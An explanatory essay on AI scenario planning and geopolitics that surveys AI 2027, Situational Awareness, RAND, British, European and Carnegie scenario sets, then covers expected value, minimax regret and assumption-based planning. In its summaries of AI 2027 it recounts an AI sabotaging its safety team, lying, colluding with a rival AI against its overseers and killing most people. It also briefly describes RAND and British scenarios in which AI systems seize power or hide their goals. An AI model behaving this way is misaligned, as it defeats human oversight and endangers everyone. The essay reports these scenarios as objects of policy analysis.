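# Geopolitical futures for advanced AI beyond the US–China race

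## Scenarios about advanced AI and the two-country race they usually tell

People who think about the future of artificial intelligence often write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of who builds the most capable systems, who tries to stop them and what happens next. In the best-known scenarios, the United States leads, China follows closely, and the contest between them determines the outcome for everyone else. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, both tell this story at length.

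### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold, written to test decisions. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event, so anyone can score it afterwards. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the standards that practitioners apply to scenarios. A scenario must be plausible, but it need not be likely, and planners do not rank the scenarios in a set by probability. It must also be internally consistent, be relevant to a decision that someone faces, and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must differ in structure and not just be variations on one base case.

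The usual example of scenario planning is the oil company Shell. In 1972 its planners wrote scenarios that ranged from producer states restricting the supply of oil to continued growth with no crisis. When Egypt and Israel went to war in October 1973 and an oil embargo followed, Shell's leadership had already worked through a story of disrupted supply, although the scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, not with war. One success proves little about the method, though, and according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario exercises correct tunnel vision and similar biases is mixed.

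In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want officials to treat forecasts about AI the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its odds. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer very little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

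### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Training sets the values of the model's vast number of internal parameters, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the theft of weights is a turning point in several of these scenarios. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models.

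Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Writers define these terms differently, and the definition can greatly affect forecasts. In one large survey of experts that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it pursues others.

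### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released his book-length manuscript on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). His geopolitical argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from military power. He argues that once AI systems can do the work of scientists, they could compress a century of progress in weapons into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then equal decades of ordinary progress in military technology. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks such an edge would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors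 could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner also had to persuade readers that China was a serious competitor. Chinese manufacturers could already make 7-nanometre chips, a few generations behind the best, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip delivered two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He considered this only a handicap. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he expected power to constrain the largest computing clusters more than chips would. He also argued that China could steal the algorithms it lacked, because American companies guarded them poorly.

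He therefore dismisses an arms-control treaty as fanciful, because either side could break out of it by letting its AI systems accelerate their own development, and each would fear that the other was about to. He hopes instead that an alliance of democracies gets far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still be ahead, but a two-month lead is too short for that. His case against a treaty depends on the claim about breakout, and so on whether each side could catch the other cheating in time.

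In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading American companies will merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, and Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars. In his scenario, superintelligence arrives by 2030. Other countries appear as partners, customers or threats. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members their industry. A wider group would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. The project must also keep Russia, North Korea and Iran from holding the world hostage. He expects the US government to act late and clumsily, as it did with Covid, and then all at once, whoever is president.

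### *AI 2027*: a shared story with two endings

Kokotajlo and his co-authors tell a month-by-month story rather than making an argument as Aschenbrenner does. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they aim for predictive accuracy, so their scenario is also meant as a forecast.

The main actors are two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and the governments behind them. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps build the next and a small lead grows. China is short of advanced chips, and in mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research and gathers its computing power at one huge site beside a nuclear plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and the American president orders cyberattacks in return, to little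 effect. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and is sabotaging the team's work. Someone leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

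In the race ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests rather than the company's. China, now three months behind and afraid of both American power and misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The president refuses because America is winning. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI persuades Beijing that America is doing the same. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans they supposedly serve. In 2029 the two countries end the arms race with a treaty built around a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both peoples but cares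 about neither. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, questions the copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it multiplies the pace of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect its position, the White House invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, and moves the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Diplomats consider a pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency, but the two governments settle on none of them, and the president chooses to race and win. By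 July 2028 both countries have superintelligence, but only the American one is aligned. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. The two systems draft a public treaty as cover and enforce the real bargain through Consensus-1, which runs on chips that can run nothing else. Around 2030 a drone-assisted coup topples the Communist Party, and countries join a world government under United Nations branding and American control.

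AI 2027 has two endings, and only two members of a ten-person committee have to change their minds to turn one into the other. The geopolitics barely changes. In both endings, China trails by months, both countries arm, and the AIs write a treaty enforced by a machine that has the same name in each. The main difference is whether the American AI is aligned. Scenario planners expect scenarios to differ from one another, and by that standard the two endings explore only one uncertainty, a technical one. This was deliberate. The race ending was written first, as the more plausible one, and the other was then written as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same branching point. Other branches were also explored, and AI 2027 invited readers to write their own.

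The rest of the world reacts to events but does not change the outcome. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, and later hints at "strategic countermeasures" that never come. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, and some call for a European project that proves too weak. Britain's AI safety institute is not told about the most important models. Taiwan has a larger role because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the story. Chinese officials discuss a blockade and an invasion, and both militaries move forces nearby, but nobody attacks in either ending. Taiwan's role is close to a plot device, since the threat raises the tension but could be removed or replaced with little effect on the rest of the story.

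AI 2027 gives more space to American politics. OpenBrain's net approval is already −35% before the leak, and Congress issues subpoenas afterwards. Public pressure also helps bring about the vote to slow down. Yet the 2028 election decides nothing about AI. The vice president trails badly in March but benefits from the treaty and wins easily, and the same committee stays in charge. In China, hawks and doves argue until the coup, but the country follows one policy throughout.

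### What has become of the dates

The dates in the two works have held up differently. When they published, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, not the middle of their range. The story places a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030 at publication. In July 2025 the team pushed the median back by another year and a half, while still considering 2027 a serious possibility. Other forecasters started with later dates and have moved them earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the previous one, and that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on compute trends fall in the 2030s.

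*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal website with evidence up to May 2026, finds Aschenbrenner's technological forecasts mostly on track. By then, the merger of American companies and the coalition of democracies he predicted had not happened. His deadline for a government project has not passed, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that a forecaster can be right about the technology and still be early or wrong about who ends up controlling it.

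### Four premises

The two-country race is the assumption that the United States and China, competing to lead in AI, determine the outcome between them. It combines four premises, any one of which could be false while the others are true: only two states matter, each acts as a single unit, states control the developers, and the two countries compete more than they cooperate.

The case for the first is mostly about resources. *AI 2027* projects that American companies will have 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute in August 2027 and China 10%, down from 12% in mid-2026. That leaves a fifth for all other countries combined, the same share as OpenBrain alone. It puts the cost of AI hardware in use worldwide during 2026 at $1 trillion, including $200 billion at OpenBrain. These figures are projections from April 2025, not measurements. The scenario's assumed ranking of developers does match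 the end of 2026, when the strongest public models are American and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. But a country's share of compute is a much better guide to whether it can build a frontier model than to whether it can prevent or disrupt one, and by the scenario's own figures most of America's chips come from Taiwan, which neither country governs.

The assumption that each country acts as one is harder to support with evidence, and both works make it mainly for convenience. Aschenbrenner expects the same government project under any administration. Kokotajlo and his co-authors show a divided committee, an angry public and rival companies, but the whole country follows once the committee has voted. Their best argument for unity is that if the outcome is decided within a few months, a handful of insiders may act before Congress, the courts or voters can, so divisions outside that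 group would have little effect.

In both works, private companies lead in America at first, and the government takes control of them once officials grasp what the companies have built. Events in 2026 give this premise only modest support. The Trump administration set out a voluntary federal approach that favours adoption, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and a new international commission on AI includes both chief executives and heads of state. Aschenbrenner would reply that this cannot last, since no government will leave a decisive weapon in private hands. He may be right, but he is predicting that officials will recognise the danger in time and that companies will give way.

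Rivalry currently has the most support. Brookings describes China as wanting to build its own institutions for governing AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* opposes the winner-takes-all view of the contest but concedes that this view has taken hold among policymakers in Washington and at most think tanks. That consensus may be partly self-serving. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure on them since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another.

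## Which futures published scenario sets leave out, and why

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* give countries other than the United States and China only minor roles, but two works are too few to generalize from. Since mid-2025, think tanks and governments have published several scenario sets that aim to cover a range of futures. Nearly all of them mention actors besides these two countries, but those actors rarely change the outcome.

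### RAND's eight futures

RAND published the most systematic American set in July 2025. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines two variables to produce eight scenarios. The first is how concentrated AGI development is, with either several developers racing closely or one in the lead. The second is the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Each scenario comes with a short story and a discussion of its assumptions.

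Four of the stories have several developers. The American side wins in *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*. In *Cold War 2*, the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, and America loses its clear economic and military edge. In *The Wild Frontier*, AGI is cheap or its weights have leaked, so states face companies, criminals and political radicals who all have it. In *The Corked Bottle*, governments respond to an AI accident by signing a treaty that limits AGI development and opens data centres to monitoring. The United States and China both sign it and then cheat.

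In the other four, one actor dominates. In *The New '90s*, the US government takes direct control of AI and its rivals fall more than a year behind. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, surveillance and industrial robots favour China while unrest weakens America. In *The AGI Coup*, a few companies in a hurry lose control of their systems, which then cooperate to take power. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, China fears permanent decline and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. RAND classes this last scenario as one where war halts AI, but the text ends before either the war or the halt.

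Pavel and colleagues drafted their scenarios from the literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. They acknowledge that the set is not exhaustive and that it assumes AGI is possible and transformative. They also note that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may omit whatever those experts overlooked.

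The scenarios are also written from Washington's perspective, which affects what the set can include. In the coalition of democracies scenario, developers in Europe and Japan also build AGI, but the allies mainly restrict access to chips and align their rules with America's, and the United States ends up as the global leader. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that America cannot keep chips from its adversaries without allied help, but no ally in the scenario makes a decision that Washington would dislike.

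They also identify a fifth possible result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain relative to the rest of the world. They give it no scenario of its own because, they argue, such gains tend to favour one side, so the first two results already partly cover it. Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is whether Washington or Beijing wins. But for Indonesia or Poland, it removes the case that matters most, since both countries would fall behind whichever superpower gained more.

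### Sets built on other variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published its scenario set, *The future of AI*, in the same month. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In *Plateau*, developers run short of good data, American investment dries up, and analysts stop expecting AI to give anyone a decisive military edge, so talk of an arms race fades. A fictional company, FrontierAI, then bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash but cheap and useful tools spread. If it works, an American rival releases a similar model with open weights and safeguards against tampering, a research collective breaks the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments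 in the United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of large models, but they can't recall the ones already online.

The British government's set covers more variables. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, rests on six uncertainties: capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office designed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed all but 13 as incoherent, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 update separates labour displacement from adoption and adds a more hopeful story.

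AI progress slows in two of the British scenarios. *Slow Burn* brings little disruption. In *Open Frontier*, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, China becomes the default supplier outside the United States and Europe, and attackers outpace defenders. Progress continues in *Transformation Economy*, where two American companies take nearly the whole market and British unemployment reaches recession levels, and in *Augmented Growth*, the hopeful addition. In *Take-Off*, an arms race between the United States and China leads both to neglect safety, and a misaligned AI hides its goals while it gains control of critical systems.

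The cooperation scale in this set runs from 1 to 5, and strategic competition persists even at 5. *Augmented Growth* scores 5 because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, agree on safety standards that others only partly follow. A separate table of shocks for workshops lists universal support for safety standards as an example of something officials do not expect. A department that used only the five scenarios would never test its policies against a working agreement between Washington and Beijing.

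Some recent works offer a framework for thinking about cases without telling a story. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built eight possible worlds from three questions with two answers each: whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Including the question about China improves on most race stories, which assume the answer. But none of the three questions covers what a third country or a company might do.

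*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, limits its subject to the United States and China. It lists five ways AGI could shift power between them: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. It then sets out the choices policymakers would face in four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to have it, one has it alone, or both have it. It includes no phase in which anyone else has AGI. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength at an acceptable cost.

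The Carnegie Endowment's set instead takes the point of view of other governments. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) ask what those governments should do depending on how fast frontier AI progresses and how large the "frontier premium" is, their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The four combinations are *Adopt for Advantage*, *Transform or Die*, *Tiered Access* and *Chokepoint World*. In *Chokepoint World*, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot copy, the United States restricts access to them, and a country's best protection may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off.

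Games can produce branches that nobody wrote in advance. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. Its facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reported in 2024 on 43 games over four years. International agreements and doubts about whether they would hold came up repeatedly, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's direction. The futures a game leaves out depend largely on its list of roles, because nobody makes unexpected choices for a country without a player.

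### What drives the endings

A branch is absent from a scenario if nothing in the text corresponds to it, mentioned if it appears but doesn't affect the ending, and driving if removing it would change the ending. Frameworks and games have no fixed ending, so this test works only on stories. The table applies it to the RAND and British stories, CFG's *Plateau*, and the summary of a European scenario from June 2026. The entries are one reading of a chosen sample, and another reader could classify several of them differently.

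Daan Juijn and seven co-authors wrote the European scenario, Europe 2031. In its *Summary* (2026), Europe becomes steadily more dependent on American AI. Its one strong source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole AI race depends on. In 2028, Washington forces the Netherlands to cut ASML's exports to China, and the other member states offer little support. In 2029, a European vote to retaliate against American rationing of AI fails. In the 2031 ending, as Schaefer (2026) retells it in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, the American vice president calls the Dutch, French and German leaders and demands control of ASML, threatening to cut off their access to American computing power.

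A middle power counts as driving an ending only if its own decision brings that ending about, so supporting an American plan counts only as a mention. A company counts as a driver only if it acts outside government control. The release of open weights counts under open networks.

| Branch | Pavel and colleagues, eight stories | CFG, *Plateau* | Government Office for Science, five stories | Europe 2031, summary |
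|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China joint governance | Driving | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Coalitions of middle powers | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Driving |
| Countries with a chip chokepoint | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Driving |
| Companies that escape or rival states | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Open and distributed networks | Driving | Driving | Driving | Mentioned |
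| A divided United States | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A divided China | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A Taiwan crisis | Mentioned | Absent | Driving | Absent |
| Nuclear-armed states outside the race | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Of the table's 36 entries, 12 are marked absent, 17 mentioned and 7 driving. RAND's set at least mentions all nine futures, and every set includes open networks, which decide an ending in three of the four sets. The criticism that scenario writers ignore these futures is much more accurate for the bottom half of the table. In this sample, a divided America or China never decides an ending, and neither does a nuclear-armed state outside the race. Russia appears in the RAND stories as one of the countries that cannot get enough chips.

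Several of these entries were close calls. In RAND's *Authoritarian Advantage*, unemployment, disinformation and civil unrest force the United States to retreat from the world. A looser definition would count this as "driving", but the government still follows a single policy, so the country is more troubled than divided. The only sign of a divided China is in *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, where Beijing fears losing control. Taiwan counts only as a "mention" in that scenario because the text offers it as one possible target and a different target would work as well.

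The British entry for Taiwan is the strangest in the table. In *Open Frontier*, AI progress slows after 2028 because a conflict, which a later passage places in East Asia, disrupts supply chains. The shortage of compute also pushes businesses towards open-weight models. A war, presumably over Taiwan, therefore helps bring about the scenario, but the scenario leaves out who fights, how the war starts and whether it ends. A government has diplomatic reasons not to publish such details, but officials who use the scenario still have to invent them.

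The table understates the role of companies. *Big AI*, another CFG scenario, has an ending called *Silicon blackmail*, in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them.

### Why the same futures drop out

Scenario writers mostly write for the government they hope to advise. RAND judges outcomes by their effect on American power. CNAS ends with recommendations for American officials, including that they prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The British scenarios focus on British jobs and on profits that flow overseas. In Canada, *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a workshop that a think tank held with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. One of the risks the paper raises is the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly.

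Authorship is not the whole explanation, since writers outside the United States give other countries only somewhat more power over events. The British and European stories have different victims from the American ones, but Washington and Beijing still make most of the important decisions. The exception is CFG's *Plateau*, in which the race fades.

There is less evidence about funding. RAND paid for its eight futures with gifts from supporters and its own income, which doesn't suggest that a client wanted a particular frame. The people who commission a paper can still set its question in advance. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and a RAND initiative asked experts to examine the dynamics of "the AGI race" for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Contributors can argue that the race is less dangerous than people think, as one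 does, but will find it harder to argue that the race is the wrong subject. Some scenario writers outside America also have financial interests. The Europe 2031 team says it includes investors in leading European AI companies, and its first recommendation is massive investment in computing power and its supply chains.

The wish to keep scenario sets manageable explains more of the omissions. Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible worlds, so the nine branches in the table would produce 2⁹, or 512. That is too many for a workshop, and writers who have to cut tend to keep the variables their experts already discuss. But the need for a short list does not determine which variables stay on it. Carnegie also uses just two variables, and its four worlds are about everyone except the superpowers.

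In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, and that the story of a race persists partly because American technology companies can use it to argue against regulation. CNAS supports the claim about China with a qualification. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. The story's usefulness to companies helps explain why officials hear it so often, but it explains the scenario sets less well. The British scenarios still list continued global competition among their main findings, although Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on them.

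### How far the two-country focus is justified

The simplest defence of focusing on the United States and China is that they have most of the resources for developing AI, an argument that rests on measurements as well as on the projections in *AI 2027*. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. In 2024, American developers produced 40 notable models, Chinese developers 15 and European ones 3. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, grants that these advantages make a focus on the two countries look warranted, because if they control the flow of chips and models, good policy in Washington and Beijing should produce a good order overall.

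Leicht objects that other advanced economies may not act as this order requires. Their governments underestimate how fast AI is moving, and their mistakes could upset the order. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that countries without frontier systems still have much influence over how advanced AI affects people's lives. Even Segal, who calls the present order bipolar, thinks private labs increasingly rival states in power and wants American strategy to prepare for that.

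The figures justify some of the omissions. A scenario writer with room for five stories can reasonably leave out the one where Canada builds the first superintelligence. But the figures give no reason to leave out a divided America or a divided China, which are the emptiest rows in the table. If two countries have nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power, a breakdown of policy inside either one could affect more of it than anything a middle power does.

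### Where the gap narrowed in 2026

Middle powers received much more attention in 2026, probably more because of events than any change in method. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. Winter-Levy and colleagues open with this episode, which showed allied governments that Washington could take away frontier AI at short notice. Europe 2031 also appeared in June. In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argued that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that together middle powers can preserve some choice between the two leaders.

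A scenario about Europe can still cover a narrow range of outcomes. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Europe 2031 scenario takes the AI race for granted and treats Europe's non-alignment as pure weakness. It argues that Europe has better relations with both superpowers than they have with each other, and that its large market should attract AI companies that need steady revenue. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner traces how the scenario removes the alternatives. In the story, open-weight models could have reduced Europe's dependence, but Washington and Beijing ban them. This leaves ASML as Europe's only leverage until the United States moves to take that too.

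## What makes a neglected scenario worth planning for

Every scenario set leaves out almost every possible future, so omitting one is a fault only if considering it would have helped someone decide better. A scenario's planning value is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by considering it in advance, minus the time and resources spent considering it and preparing for it.

A scenario can be likely, vivid or important and still have little planning value. A continued race between the United States and China is likely, but a defence ministry that already plans for it gains almost nothing from another scenario about it. The coup against the Communist Party in *AI 2027* is vivid, which makes people more likely to discuss it but no better prepared for it. A superintelligence killing everyone would be the most important event in history, but Portugal's fisheries ministry would probably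 make the same decisions this year whether or not it had considered that possibility.

A scenario's planning value also depends on who is planning. The case RAND left out, in which both superpowers gain relative to everyone else, is very useful for Indonesian planners to consider but of little use to American ones.

The economist Thomas Schelling described how planners overlook such cases in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, a study of America's failure to foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. Planners, he wrote, tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A contingency that nobody has studied looks strange, so people think it improbable and don't study it. Schelling conceded that the attack may have been a long shot. But war with the United States was a long shot for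 Japan too, and once Japan had decided on war, attacking the fleet was hardly reckless. A planner would have given an attack on Hawaii a low probability, but a much higher one on the assumption that Japan was going to start a war.

### A worked example with invented payoffs

Suppose a government is deciding how to run its public services on AI. Under Policy A, it buys everything from one American supplier. Under Policy B, it pays more to keep a second, weaker system running as well. In the neglected scenario, the US government cuts off foreign access to the best models, as it did for a time in June 2026. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

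| | Race continues | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, one supplier | 10 | −20 |
| Policy B, two systems | 7 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that access ends. The expected value of Policy A is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The expected value of Policy B is 7(1 − p) + 4p, or 7 − 3p. The two are equal when 27p = 3, so Policy B is better when p exceeds 1/9, about 11%.

A government that has never considered losing access will choose A. If the probability of losing access is 20%, A is worth 4 and B is worth 6.4, so considering that possibility gains the government 2.4, minus the effort of the analysis. At 5%, A is worth 8.5 and B is worth 6.85, so the government still chooses A and the analysis takes effort without changing the decision.

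That result changes if officials find a precaution that only slightly lowers the payoff when the race continues. Suppose they could keep Policy A and also test an open-weight model as a fallback. This lowers the payoff by 0.2 if the race continues and limits the loss to 2 if access ends. The combination has an expected value of 9.8 − 11.8p, which beats Policy A alone at any probability above about 1.1%. At 5%, its expected value is 9.21, a gain of 0.71, so the fallback is justified even though switching to B is not.

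The arithmetic assumes that p is the same under every policy, but it may not be. A country with one supplier is easier to coerce, so Policy A could make a cut-off more likely.

### Choosing without a probability

Officials may be unable to agree even on whether p is above or below 11%. They can still use minimax regret, a rule that doesn't depend on p. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its value there and the value of the best available policy. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the race continues, A has no regret and B has a regret of 3. If access ends, B has no regret and A has a regret of 24, because A's value is −20 and B's is 4. The rule therefore selects B, whose largest regret is 3, compared with 24 for A.

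Minimax regret ignores p. It selects B over the fallback option because the fallback's largest regret, 6, is higher than B's, even when p is 5% and the fallback is worth 2.36 more in expectation. It would still select B if p were one in a million. The rule also depends on options that nobody chooses. Adding to A and B a reckless policy worth 40 in a race and −30 if access ends makes the largest regrets 30 for A, 33 for B and 34 for the reckless policy. The rule now selects A, although nothing about A or B has changed.

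Expected value is the better rule when planners can defend a rough range for p, because they usually need to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. It also suits recurring decisions, where gains and losses average out. Minimax regret makes more sense when nobody can defend even a rough range, when one of the losses is irreversible, or when people who assign very different probabilities must agree on one policy. In these cases someone must first check that the branch is plausible, because otherwise anyone could dictate the policy by inventing a bad enough future.

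### Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

Both rules apply only to branches that somebody has already noticed. Planners can look for the others with assumption-based planning, which starts from an existing plan rather than a list of possible futures. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* breaks the method into five steps. Planners first list the plan's assumptions. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could overturn them. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

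Policy A rests on the assumption that American models will stay available. That assumption is load-bearing, and the events of June 2026 showed it is vulnerable. A draft export rule in Washington would be a signpost. A contract or treaty guaranteeing notice before any cut-off would be a shaping action, and the tested fallback would be a hedging action. Many AI plans also rest on premises of the two-country race, for example that the American government will follow a single policy.

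The dangerous assumptions are mostly those that nobody has written down. Dewar recommends giving outsiders a list labelled as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because a fresh reader will often add one that seemed too obvious to mention. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. In 1987 Dewar's method showed that a proposed American military doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the drafters revised the doctrine to address this. Both examples come from Dewar, who developed the method and admits that the surprises a method prevents are hard to count. The method also cannot produce a complete set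 of scenarios, and it adds little in a stable world.

Robust decision making uses a computer model for a similar search. Analysts test a proposed policy in the model under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for those in which it fails. They then adjust the policy so that it fails in fewer of them, and compare the trade-offs of each adjustment. They want a policy that does acceptably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a search for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

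Climate researchers can run models of the economy and the atmosphere thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments and companies would respond to AGI, so planners will have to use the same reasoning without most of the computing. For example, the government can work out that Policy A becomes a mistake if the probability of a cut-off exceeds 1/9, without first agreeing on a forecast.

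Sarma and colleagues want governments to set such thresholds for AI itself. If AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they had substantially automated more than half of AI research, officials would have to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away. Agreeing on these triggers in advance makes it harder to dismiss the evidence later.

### Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

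Companies adopted scenario planning long before researchers tested it. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. Yet a literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two measured confidence and reached opposite results. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident, but the study had no control group. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts than a control group did. In the third experiment, scenarios made students less susceptible to how a problem was framed.

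Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments with experts whom American transport agencies had invited to help choose investments for the next 30 years. The experts gave their views before a one-day workshop, and again after working through one scenario or after seeing the results from several. At an ocean port, 69.5% of the judgements changed between the first survey and the last, but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

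A planner would hope for a shift towards flexible options if a neglected scenario might occur. But these experiments had no control group either, so a day of talking with colleagues might have caused the same shift. They also don't show that the flexible choices were better, and the experts were not accountable for their recommendations.

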